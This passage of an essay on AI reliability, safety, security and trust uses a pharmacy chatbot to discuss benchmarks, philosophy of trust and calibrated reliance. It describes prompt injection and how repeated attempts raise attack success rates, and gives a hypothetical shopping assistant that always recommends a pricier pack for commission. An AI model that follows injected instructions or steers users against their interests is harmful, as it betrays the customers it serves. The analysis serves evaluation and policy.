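All four models did far better than they would have if their failures were independent, because the failures cluster on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try and right on all four tries at the same question 97.5% of the time, so it nearly always got a question right every time or wrong every time. Failures on different variations in a group, however, were close to independent. Among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its near-twins. A chatbot that correctly answers "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" may therefore still fail on some harmless rewording,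 and testers can't easily guess which one.

Different models tend to fail on the same wording. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation, while the models rarely failed the other three questions. A pharmacy that uses a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had got it wrong, so the set is full of known weak spots and the scores don't estimate how often these models fail at easy questions in general. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions, which is worse than the best models on a single try. The researchers didn't ask the same person repeatedly, so there is no human figure for consistency. Misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only groups, the top nine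 models got all 16 right 83% to 97% of the time, which is the more relevant range for a text-only chatbot.

The exam counts a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, which lowered its score for 16 out of 16 by 4.4 percentage points. Counting refusals this way seems fair for questions about coffee mugs, but it would be a poor rule for a medicines chatbot, because declining to name a dose is a very different failure from naming the wrong one.

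Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied agents instead of single answers. They gave 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 two sets of tasks, five times each: general research and file handling, and airline customer service. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a good deal but reliability rose only a little. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the instruction.

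Their main measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They chose this measure to separate consistency from ability, and it does. But a chatbot that always gives the wrong dose would count as perfectly consistent, so the score alone doesn't measure reliability in the ordinary sense.

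Their newest models, such as GPT-5.5, are a generation old. On Kelly's exam, the share of groups with all 16 answers right rose from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The exam's tasks are much simpler than an agent's, but consistency can evidently improve quite fast.

### Accidents and attacks

None of these tests involves an attacker. Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that earlier models got wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail on purpose, but neither group searched for the particular weak spots of the model being tested. Zhao's formula for the probability of a dangerous failure also leaves out attackers. It weights each question by how often customers ask it, and those weights don't apply when an attacker chooses the question.

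Suppose an unusual combination of words makes the chatbot give a dangerous answer, and one question in a million contains it. At 10,000 questions a day, customers would run into the failure about once every hundred days, but an attacker who discovers the combination can produce it every time. The average failure rate is therefore nearly useless as a measure of security. A far more informative measure would be how long a determined person needs to find the combination.

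Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and the receiver recalculates it to see whether noise has garbled anything. The checksum reliably catches accidental errors, but an eavesdropper who knows how it works can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop them, the sender has to use a calculation that depends on a secret key.

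The best-known attack on AI agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in content the system reads, like the planted web page in the pharmacy example. A language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text and can mistake one for the other. The pharmacy's customers would have no reason to write such text, so even a huge sample of their questions would not test whether the system resists the attack.

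Attackers can also raise their chance of success by trying again. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, reports that when the US AI Safety Institute repeated its attacks on an agent, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern in the safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface, without extra safeguards, a single attempt at prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and still 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed on all 200 attempts.

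Assuming that attempts are independent is misleading here too, but this time it overestimates the attacker's success. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of succeeding, eight attempts would be enough to reach 79%. It took 200, presumably because some of the test situations were much harder to break than others. An attack success rate should therefore be reported with at least the number of attempts and the setting. For example, a provider that publishes only the coding figure could truthfully advertise a 0% success rate.

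Even then, the figure depends on who was attacking. In a public competition described by Dziemian (2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. NIST advises evaluators to keep adapting their attacks, because a system that resists the known ones may have other weaknesses. A fixed set of attacks mostly measures whether the developer has seen it before. A fixed set of ordinary questions also goes out of date, but not because customers are trying to make the system fail.

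### What combining them gains and loses

Dependability engineers handle reliability, safety and security together because one chain of faults can threaten all three, and the same reason holds for AI. If someone hijacks a car and it then crashes, a security breach has led to a safety failure. A safety flaw can also lead to a security breach, as when attackers extract private data from a model that is too ready to do as it is told. Lin and colleagues add that a fix for one weakness can open another. A company with separate safety and security teams may miss these connections.

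The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge, which killed 193 people, shows the danger of such divisions. In the analysis that Leveson reproduces, different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decided sensibly on the information they had, but nobody saw how the decisions combined.

Khlaaf proposes making security part of the safety analysis. A hazard is any condition that can lead to harm, so the team can treat a threat from an attacker as one kind of hazard and assess how it would affect people. The chip company NVIDIA takes a similar approach in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which defines safety and security separately but studies security through its effects on users. It defines trustworthiness as safety and security combined with testing and auditing.

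When two properties share causes, a tester can also use results for one to make a reasonable guess about the other. Among the models that Deniz and colleagues tested, those that coped well with unfamiliar writing styles also tended to resist deliberately misleading wording, with a correlation of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match.

But privacy can't be guessed from the other qualities in this way. Its correlations with them averaged only 0.13, ignoring whether they were positive or negative. Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.5 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model drop its safeguards, and 48.4 for privacy. GPT-4o scored 51.4 and 91.1 on the same measures. Security includes preventing data theft as well as resisting jailbreaks, so even security alone covers qualities that vary separately.

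A total score hides differences between these qualities. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the overall score in these tests rose by almost 4 points while privacy fell by almost 22. Similarly, suppose one chatbot scores 70 on reliability, safety and security, while another scores 95 on reliability and safety but 20 on security. Both average 70, but a pharmacy would be reckless to give its prescription records to the second. The ranking also depends on the user's priorities. When Deniz and colleagues reweighted the scores for six kinds of user, such as a hospital or a programmer, GPT-4o's rank varied by 13 places.

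Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average. They treat safety as a minimum that an agent has to meet, whatever its other scores.

Combining the four also hides conflicts between them. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage. The protections that keep a nuclear weapon from going off by accident also make it less likely to go off on command. Safety measures can even cause accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

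The best-measured conflict in language models is between resisting misuse and answering harmless questions, which Deniz and colleagues call a "safety tax". Models that were better at resisting jailbreaks tended to be worse at answering harmless questions. The correlation was fairly weak, at −0.39, and accounted for about 15% of the variation. GPT-5 scored around 90 on both, so good engineering can apparently avoid much of the tradeoff, but developers have less reason to try if they report only a combined score.

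Loose vocabulary adds to the problem. Khlaaf points out that in cybersecurity, red-teaming means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI companies use the term to mean probing a model for harmful answers, which is closer to a safety test. A customer who reads that a chatbot has been "red-teamed for safety and security" could easily think that someone tried to steal the records.

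On balance, the evidence favours analysing the four together and reporting them separately, with a minimum for each. The arguments for combining them are about finding problems, while the strongest arguments against are about scores and claims, so the two are compatible. Many guidelines instead combine the words in a heading and leave the analysis to whoever applies the guidelines. Measurement also lags. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, found well-developed measures for fairness but only starting points for the EU's other requirements, including technical robustness and safety.

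Trustworthiness can't be separated from the other three in the same way, because whether a system deserves trust depends on them and on the task. But a system doesn't have to be highly reliable at everything to deserve trust. A pharmacy chatbot that can answer only half of customers' questions may deserve trust on that half if it recognises the rest and passes them to a pharmacist. Rabanser and colleagues test a similar ability by asking agents after each task how confident they are. Newer models' average confidence matches their average success rate more closely. On the general research tasks, however, they had not become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which is the ability the pharmacy chatbot would need.

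## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

If a pharmacist promises to keep the last box of a medicine for a customer and then sells it to someone else, the customer can reasonably feel betrayed. If the shop's automatic door jams, the customer may be annoyed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. The philosopher Annette Baier drew this contrast between trust and reliance in 1986. She wrote that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed" (quoted in Freiman, 2022, *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*), whereas reliance can only be disappointed. Several philosophers have concluded that nobody can really trust an AI system, so no AI system can be trustworthy.

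If trusting something only means accepting a risk of harm because one expects it to do as one hopes, many people clearly trust chatbots. Baier uses a narrower definition, in which the person who trusts counts on the other's goodwill. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and plan around it, but if they know his reasons they don't trust him. If he stopped treating them well, they would be disappointed but not betrayed, because they had never trusted him.

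### The argument that "trustworthy AI" is a category mistake

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 guidelines. That same week he published an article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, which called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also called it a marketing story that industry had invented, "a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers". Freiman rightly separates the two complaints, since a company can build a marketing story on a perfectly sound concept. (Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.)

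Ryan compares three accounts of trust. All three require the person who trusts to be confident in the other party, believe it competent, and be vulnerable to what it does. A passenger in a self-driving car can meet all these conditions. The accounts differ over motives. On the rational account, motives don't matter, and trust is a prediction about behaviour. The affective account requires the trusted party to act out of goodwill. The normative account requires it to act because it ought to, and to be a suitable target of blame if it doesn't. Ryan thinks that AI satisfies only the rational account, and that this account describes reliance rather than trust.

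Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, disagree with this conclusion but state the argument very clearly. It has two premises:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.

If both are true, AI systems can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, because trustworthiness doesn't apply to them, just as colour doesn't apply to numbers.

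The second premise looks fairly safe, though one of Ryan's reasons for it is out of date. Ryan was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and described their apparent emotions as pre-defined, programmed responses, but nobody writes a modern chatbot's answers in advance. Still, sympathetic-sounding text is weak evidence that a chatbot cares whether the warfarin customer bleeds. The point about responsibility is stronger, since the customer can't sue a chatbot or get it struck off a professional register.

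Some philosophers reply that AI has a minimal kind of agency. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, report an argument based on the Berlin key, which its owner can't take out of the lock without locking the door. According to the argument, the key helps lock the door, so it is an agent in a weak sense, and an AI system can be one too. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such weak agency can support the expectations involved in trust, and they seem right, since a key can't betray anyone.

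The first premise is much more doubtful. Ryan defends it with examples. When a lift breaks down or a dog left at home tears up the sofa, the owner can be disappointed but hardly betrayed. In another example, from the philosopher Herman Tavani, a robot chauffeur refuses to drive through a red light although the owner's wife urgently needs to get to a hospital. The owner feels let down, but Tavani concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal.

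These cases show that machines can't betray people. That would rule out trusting machines only if all trust involved the possibility of betrayal, which is the point in dispute. Zanotti and colleagues observe that philosophers disagree about which relationships count as trust, so nobody can test a definition against an agreed list. Everyday speech doesn't settle the question either, because people say that they trust their bathroom scales and rely on their cardiologist. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* adds that anyone who applies the standards of human trust to machines must justify doing so. That demand is fair, but using the word "trust" for both people and machines also encourages people to expect the same of both.

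So "trustworthy AI" is a category mistake on one prominent understanding of trust, but not on others. Ryan's practical objection doesn't depend on which understanding is correct. If people think of a machine as the trusted party, they may blame it when something goes wrong, and its makers may escape blame. Ryan imagines a car manufacturer denying responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decision. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist whose work Durán and Pozzi discuss, expects malicious developers to blame their software's autonomy in the same way.

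The weak point in Ryan's argument is the claim that calling an AI system trustworthy shifts blame away from its makers. Ryan offers no evidence that courts or customers are more lenient with makers when a product is called trustworthy. A company could also try to avoid blame by saying that its "reliable" system had suffered a freak malfunction. Who pays for an accident depends mostly on liability law. But customers don't think only about liability, and someone who believes that a chatbot lied to them may never ask who chose it or who decided not to test it.

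### What reliability can and cannot justify

Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". In their survey, Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which Ryan's term would leave out. Different philosophers identify this factor as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Durán and Pozzi ask what could justify each part of trust.

Computational reliabilism is one theory of when people can justifiably rely on an AI system. It holds that a person can be justified in believing a system's output without knowing how the system works, provided that the process behind it gives scientifically valid outputs more often than not. Evidence for this can come from the system's technical performance, the scientific knowledge and practice that went into it, and other people's scrutiny of its results. For example, during the COVID-19 pandemic, a system from the company BenevolentAI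 identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the original team then advised caution for those patients. On this theory, the dispute strengthened the grounds for believing the system's output.

"More often than not" is a very low standard for a medicines chatbot. Durán and Pozzi raise a related worry about a cancer detector that is usually right but tells one patient with cancer that they are healthy. The system still counts as reliable overall, but it isn't clear whether doctors may keep relying on it as before. Assessors also rarely have all the relevant evidence, so they can give too much weight to the few indicators they have.

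Reliability, however high, also doesn't settle whether a system can be trusted. Durán and Pozzi give the example of a neural network that researchers trained to identify criminals from photographs of faces, with a reported accuracy of 95%. They are willing to call it reliable but say a judge couldn't trust it, because sentencing someone for the curve of their nose would violate that person's rights.

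The network's reliability is also questionable outside the test. Suppose it classifies 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else correctly, and one person in 100 is a criminal. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about 16% of those it flagged would be criminals. But the objection to the judge would hold even if the network made no mistakes, because a court is supposed to punish people for what they have done, and accuracy does not show that a face is an acceptable reason for a sentence.

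Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, whose work Durán and Pozzi also discuss, try to explain trust in terms of reliance alone. A doctor who starts using a diagnostic system checks its answers and updates their opinion of it. On this account, the doctor trusts the system once they stop checking. This resembles the dependability engineers' idea of trust as making no provision for failure. It describes a real change in behaviour that matters for safety, but it's less clear that it separates trust from reliance, because people also rely on things they never check, such as the floor.

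### A separate kind of trust for machines

Zanotti and colleagues propose that trust in AI differs from trust in people and has its own conditions. They start from what the term "trustworthy AI" is useful for. In the EU guidelines, it covers fairness, transparency and respect for people's autonomy as well as performance, and a system can meet those standards without having a conscience.

Both kinds of trust, however, start from reliability, require something ethical in addition, and give some assurance to a person exposed to risk. Someone climbing a rickety ladder while a colleague holds it can't be certain the colleague will pay attention, but knows the colleague has a moral obligation not to let them fall. For AI, the assurance is supposed to come from the values and limits people have built into the system and from human oversight of its use.

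Zanotti and colleagues' main example is software that detects skin cancer. Some of these systems did very well in testing but significantly worse on dark skin, because the training data contained too few examples of it. Zanotti and colleagues take this as a sign that reliability isn't enough. But if reliability is stated separately for each group of users, as Zhao recommends, the systems could equally be called unreliable. Ryan's vocabulary is harder to apply when a system works equally well for everyone but something else is wrong, for instance when no doctor reviews its diagnoses or patients don't know a machine made them.

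These harder cases are also a problem for Zanotti and colleagues. Accountability and good data governance are things that people do. An algorithm can't answer for its mistakes or decide who may see a patient's file. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) make this criticism in *Beyond the algorithm*, and it suggests that some of what is called "human–AI trust" is trust in the humans.

Zanotti and colleagues argue that AI systems warrant a special kind of trust, while machines such as lifts do not, because AI systems act more independently, are harder to understand and increasingly make decisions with large effects on people's lives. These are differences of degree, so the boundary will be blurry, but that seems tolerable because the same is true of most useful categories.

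### A shopping assistant on commission

Two other philosophers, Simion and Kelp, want a single account of trustworthiness that fits both people and machines. Song and colleagues explain that Simion and Kelp define it as a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and hold that a machine's obligations come from its functions. A machine can have a function because its designers intended it or because earlier machines of the same type did something useful that led people to keep making them, and a knife has the function of cutting for both reasons.

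The second kind of function matters when a system is badly designed. Suppose someone deliberately builds a cancer detector that ignores the most common tumours. It works as its designer intended, but people keep building cancer detectors because they find tumours, and this one misses many of them. When the two functions conflict, the one based on past success takes priority, so the detector isn't trustworthy.

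This account doesn't depend on claims about machine psychology. It also gives a reason for including an item on a list of principles, which most guidelines don't do. For example, a credit-scoring system's job might include explaining its decisions, because rejected applicants need to know what to change, while a different system might do its job well without explanations.

According to Song and colleagues, the philosopher J. Adam Carter raises the worry that something without consciousness or intentions can't have obligations. "Obligation" seems to have a weaker sense when applied to such things, as when people say that a knife ought to cut but don't blame it for being blunt.

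Critics have pointed out a more damaging problem with the account, which is that some machines reliably perform functions that work against their users. A recommender system, which selects the next video or post, may exist to keep people watching, and it may do this by showing them things that make them angry. It fulfils both its intended function and the function that explains its success, so it counts as trustworthy on this account.

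Suppose the pharmacy chain adds a shopping assistant to its website, and the assistant's provider earns a commission on each sale. A customer with hay fever asks for the cheapest tablets that will work. Two packs contain the same drug in the same dose. The branded pack costs £9 and pays £1.80 in commission, while the plain pack costs £3 and pays 15p. The assistant recommends the branded pack every time. It has still met its obligations on Simion and Kelp's test, because it earns commission, which is what the provider designed it to do and why shops keep installing such assistants.

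Simion and Kelp could reply that helping customers is also one of the assistant's functions, because customers would abandon it if it didn't help them. But customers leave only if they notice that it isn't helping, and someone who never sees the £3 pack will probably come back next summer. So commercial success favours assistants that seem helpful, and only some of them are.

A better repair derives the machine's obligations from the role it fills. A pharmacist who hears this question ought to mention the £3 pack, so an assistant that answers in the pharmacist's place ought to mention it too. These duties can change with how people work with the machine. A diagnostic system needn't explain a diagnosis to a patient if the doctor can, but it takes on that duty if doctors come to depend on it so heavily that they no longer understand their patients' cases.

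Roles can be ambiguous, though. A salesperson on commission has weaker duties than a pharmacist, and shoppers who know about the commission give the advice less weight. The assistant's role depends partly on how the chain labels it, because "Ask our pharmacy adviser" creates an obligation that "sponsored suggestions" doesn't.

"Reliable AI" wouldn't help the customer here, because the assistant earns commission very reliably. Baier's distinction between trust and reliance is more useful, because the customer who finds out about the £3 pack has good reason to feel betrayed by the chain if it knew about the arrangement, and by the provider if it hid the arrangement from the chain.

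### Trusting the whole arrangement

Ryan does not deny that people can trust companies. Users of the auction site eBay rely on its software to process payments and trust the company to deal with fraudsters. Unlike artefacts, institutions can make commitments, apologise, pay compensation and change their rules, and these differences matter to Ryan. Philosophers disagree about whether trusting a company means trusting the organisation itself or everyone in it. Ryan discusses an airline passenger who resents poor service without resenting any particular employee, which suggests that people can direct resentment at the organisation itself.

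The goodwill account doesn't fit companies very well either. A pharmacy chain that protects its customers' records only because it fears a fine is in the same position as Potter's employer, so on this account customers merely rely on it. Many would be content with that. If trust requires only that the other party has made a commitment, as the philosopher Katherine Hawley holds, companies qualify much more easily.

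The simplest version of this position is that trusting an AI system is a figure of speech for trusting the people behind it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* takes this view, and Freiman gives the example of someone crossing a bridge, who trusts its builders and the people who maintain it. Durán and Pozzi object that engineers can't always foresee what a system that learns will do, so a failure may not be a breach of anyone's trust. This is true of some failures, but a provider that couldn't predict its chatbot's answers could still have tested them, warned customers about the gaps and watched for complaints, and it can betray people by doing none of these.

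Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, model trustworthy AI on trustworthy institutions. The system must be competent at its task and responsive to the morally important facts of the situation, and there must be public evidence of both. They apply this only to systems that help decide whether a person qualifies for some benefit or harm, such as a loan, so the medicines chatbot would fall outside it. Requiring public evidence is useful to customers, but it changes the concept of trustworthiness, because a person can ordinarily deserve trust without anyone having proof of it.

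The fullest version of the position is the network account, which *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) proposed in reply to Simion and Kelp. It requires the technology to be reliable and the other agents involved to be trustworthy. Song and colleagues now divide the network into four parts: the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the social and legal system that deals with harm. They rank the qualities that each part needs, with the technology's reliability first, and set a minimum for each quality. A network that misses one of the high-priority minimums is untrustworthy. Strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another only above the minimums.

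They test this on two imaginary systems for detecting breast cancer. The first is 95% accurate, but its developers don't commit to fairness or tell users about malfunctions, doctors lack the training to interpret its results, and no legal framework assigns liability. The second is less than 70% accurate and its doctors also lack training, but its developers are open about its faults and the law provides for compensation. Song and colleagues judge both systems untrustworthy, and the second worse because it is unreliable.

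They admit that many people will have the opposite intuition, and that different settings in their formula would reverse the ranking. They also concede that the minimums may be somewhat arbitrary. Such choices are hard to avoid, but they mean the method organises a judgement about trustworthiness more than it produces one. Song and colleagues suggest that reliability above 95% might be a reasonable demand in medicine, but if the medicines chatbot answered 400 questions a day, 95% reliability would mean 20 wrong answers.

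The network account explains the commission case well, since the problem there is the business arrangement rather than the software. Its weakness is that people who trust everyone in the network can easily end up trusting no one in particular. Song and colleagues try to prevent this by making companies, developers and professionals share strict liability, so that they would have to pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Even then, a customer with a bleed might not know whom to contact first.

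### Who promises "AI you can trust"?

Suppose the pharmacy chain adopts a guideline that promises its customers "AI you can trust". For Ryan, the chain makes this promise, and only the chain or the people in it can break it. A wrong answer about warfarin is a failure of the chatbot, but the chain betrays its customers if it knew about such answers and left the chatbot running, or if it refuses to deal with the complaint. The chain would be more accurate if it told customers which questions they can rely on the chatbot to answer, and promised that they can trust the chain to correct mistakes.

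In Zanotti and colleagues' view, the promise is also about the chatbot itself. The promise would be false if the chatbot gave worse advice to customers who write in Polish, even if its average accuracy was excellent and nobody at the chain had lied. The provider could break the chain's promise through its choice of training data.

Simion and Kelp's account makes the promise easier to keep than customers would expect, because the chain could keep it with the commission-earning assistant as long as the assistant did what it was for. To be of any use to customers, the promise would have to specify whose interests the assistant serves.

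If the trusted party is the whole network, the chain is promising things it doesn't control. The provider can break the promise overnight by changing the model, and a legislature can weaken it by making compensation harder to get. The chain can honestly promise only to do its own part, such as testing each new version before customers see it. It can also name whoever is responsible for the rest. A trade association or government that writes the guideline controls even less, but it can promise to check on the companies that sign it, and customers can hold it to that promise.

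## Is consumer trust a fit goal?

A pharmacy chain that advertises its chatbot as "AI you can trust" wants to keep that promise and wants customers to believe it. Few people would dispute the first aim. The second is more doubtful, although most guidelines that discuss trust take it for granted. Philosophers have questioned whether anyone can trust a machine, but that matters little here, because customers who believe the promise will act on the chatbot's advice whether or not their attitude counts as trust.

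### Why anyone would want consumers to trust AI

People who reject a system that works lose its benefits. Lee and See (2004) call this disuse in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automated systems. They give the example of paper-mill operators who lost some of the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them. Kraus (2019) notes in *The more you know* that drivers who distrust an automated car may similarly keep control when the automation would drive more safely.

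Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, make the broader claim that society will get the possible benefits of AI, such as better harvests, faster responses to disasters and new drugs, only if people trust the systems. That is a little too strong, since a patient can benefit from a drug that chemists found with AI without knowing how they found it. The claim is more plausible for products that consumers choose for themselves.

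Trust also saves effort. Lee and See point out that it replaces supervision when nobody can watch a system directly, and guides people's choices when a system is too complex to understand fully. A customer who insisted on understanding a language model before using it would never ask it about hay fever tablets.

Economists would add that a market can lose its good products when customers can't tell them from bad ones. Suppose half of all medicines apps are good and half are bad. A good app is worth £10 a month to a customer and costs £7 to run, while a bad one is worth £2 and costs £1. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, £6. Good providers can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and customers who realise this won't pay more than £2. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example.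 Customers and good providers would both gain from a sale at £8, but customers have no reason to believe that an app offered at that price is good.

Finally, a company that needs its customers' trust has a reason to deserve it, as Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff in 2002. Say the chatbot's provider could save £200,000 by skipping the tests before an update, but would lose £1 million in future profits if customers found out. Skipping the tests pays only if the chance of discovery is below 20%.

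These are good arguments, but the two commercial ones support something narrower than trust. If customers trusted every app and paid £8, half of them would gain £2 a month and the other half would lose £6. Customers need a way to tell the apps apart. Reputation also works only when customers notice failures, and they rarely notice a data leak or a slightly wrong dose. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the provider in the example saves money by skipping the tests, and it risks even less if its customers trust it regardless.

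### O'Neill's objection

The best-known critic of the goal is the philosopher Onora O'Neill. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls having more trust "a stupid aim" and mentions the people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings. She proposes aiming instead for "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust".

Her talk is about people and institutions, but its argument applies easily to chatbots. If someone asks whether you trust primary school teachers, she says, the sensible reply is "To do what?" She might trust a particular teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Opinion polls don't capture these distinctions. A customer could likewise trust the chatbot's advice about ibuprofen but distrust it with a record of their antidepressants, and would struggle to tell a pollster whether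 they trusted AI.

For O'Neill, deciding whether to trust someone means judging whether they are competent, honest and reliable in the relevant matter. She has competent and honest friends she wouldn't trust to post a letter, because they forget things. She also objects to talk of "rebuilding trust", because trust is something other people give, so a company can't build it. A company can only be trustworthy and provide usable evidence that it is. For example, the shop where she buys her socks takes them back without asking questions. This policy makes the shop vulnerable to her, which is good evidence that it means what it says.

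A refund would also help in the market for medicines apps, because customers would return the apps they found to be bad and the providers would lose money on each return. But while anyone can see that socks are the wrong colour, a customer who takes the wrong dose may never connect it with the dizziness that follows. A guarantee for medical advice would therefore have to rest on checks by someone other than the customer.

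Defenders of the goal can reply that nobody wants more trust in fraudsters. They call for more trust in AI because they think people distrust it more than the facts warrant, and where that is true, it makes sense to trust it more. This reply is fair for a particular product that someone has tested, but it doesn't justify a campaign to raise trust in "AI" as a whole, which includes both good and bad products.

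A harder problem for O'Neill is that intelligent trust requires consumers to assess a chatbot, and they have neither the time nor the training to do so. She admits that judging trustworthiness is difficult and that attempts to make it easier can backfire. A midwife once told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. Evidence of trustworthiness therefore has to be simple enough for consumers to use and quick enough to produce that it doesn't crowd out the work itself.

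### Calibrated trust, with numbers

Lee and See turned a similar idea into a standard for designers, now called calibrated trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. In one of their cases, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

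A small model makes the costs easier to compare. Say a right answer from the medicines chatbot is worth 10 to a customer, a wrong one costs 90, and not using the chatbot is worth 0. If the chatbot is right with probability r, relying on it is worth on average

10r − 90(1 − r) = 100r − 90

so it pays only if r is above 90%.

| Reliability | Average value of relying | The costly mistake |
|---|---|---|
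| 80% | −10 | relying, which costs 10 per use |
| 90% | 0 | neither |
| 97% | +7 | not relying, which costs 7 per use |
| 99% | +9 | not relying, which costs 9 per use |

A customer therefore loses 10 per use if a company persuades them to rely on the 80% chatbot, and 7 if a scare story puts them off the 97% chatbot. Anyone who thinks only about gullible consumers ignores the second loss. But if the company earns a small fee per question, it gains from persuading the customer to rely on either chatbot.

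The threshold depends on the stakes. Relying on an answer is worthwhile if reliability exceeds the loss from a wrong answer divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a right one. If the gain is 10, the threshold is 50% for a question about opening hours, where the loss from a mistake might be only 10, and 99% for a question about warfarin, where it might be 990.

The right level of trust in the chatbot also depends on the customer's alternative, so no single level is correct at all times. In the daytime the customer can ring the pharmacist, and if that is worth 8, the chatbot has to be right more than 98% of the time to be the better choice. At two in the morning the customer may otherwise have to guess, and if guessing is worth −20 on average, the chatbot only has to be right more than 70% of the time. A customer with a chatbot that is right 97% of the time should therefore rely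 on it at night and ring the pharmacist during the day.

Lee and See use two further terms to describe trust. Resolution is how finely trust varies with a system's capability, and functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions of the system. Both can matter more than the overall level of trust. For example, half of a customer's questions might be simple ones, which the chatbot gets right 97% of the time, and half might concern drug interactions, which it gets right 80% of the time. Relying on every answer would lose 1.5 per question on average, and relying on none would gain nothing. A customer who relied on the simple answers and took the other questions to a pharmacist would gain 3.5 from the chatbot, plus whatever the pharmacist's advice is worth. An advertisement that increased this customer's trust in all the chatbot's answers would only do harm.

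### What the model leaves out

The model includes only the customer's gains and losses, but other people can get hurt. Kraus points out that too much trust in an automated car endangers other road users as well as the driver. A chatbot can also endanger them by wrongly telling a customer that it's fine to drive after taking a hay fever tablet that causes drowsiness. Suppose the chatbot is 92% reliable and each wrong answer causes other people an average loss of 60, on top of the customer's loss of 90. The customer then gains an average of 2 per use, while other people lose 4.8. Trust that is perfectly calibrated from the customer's point of view therefore produces a net loss of 2.8 per use.

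Better-informed customers wouldn't solve this. Somebody has to require a higher standard, here about 94%, or make the provider pay for the harm to others. (Distrust can hurt other people too, for instance when someone ignores good advice about an infection and passes it on.)

The model also assumes that somebody knows r, but the customer usually doesn't. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 29 independent questions correctly in a row. A customer would therefore have to check about 29 answers, and find them all correct, before concluding with reasonable confidence that a chatbot is right more than 90% of the time. Hardly anyone will do this, but a tester can do it once and publish a result that everybody can use, at least until the provider changes the chatbot.

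According to *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025), how accurately people judge an AI system's trustworthiness depends on whether relevant cues are available and whether people notice and use them. Their judgements also affect other people's, so one customer's mistake can spread to the rest of their family.

The best argument for general trust also depends on customers' ignorance. Suppose 70% of medicines apps are 97% reliable, the rest are 80% reliable, and customers can't tell which is which. Persuading everyone to rely on their app gains an average of 1.9 per use, which is better than leaving everyone distrustful. General trust does better than general distrust as long as more than about 59% of the apps are the more reliable kind.

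But the average doesn't show that people with bad apps lose 10 every time. With reliable labels, they would avoid those apps, and the gain would rise to 4.9. The 59% isn't a safe margin either, because customers who trust everything make the market more attractive to bad providers.

### Trust and monitoring

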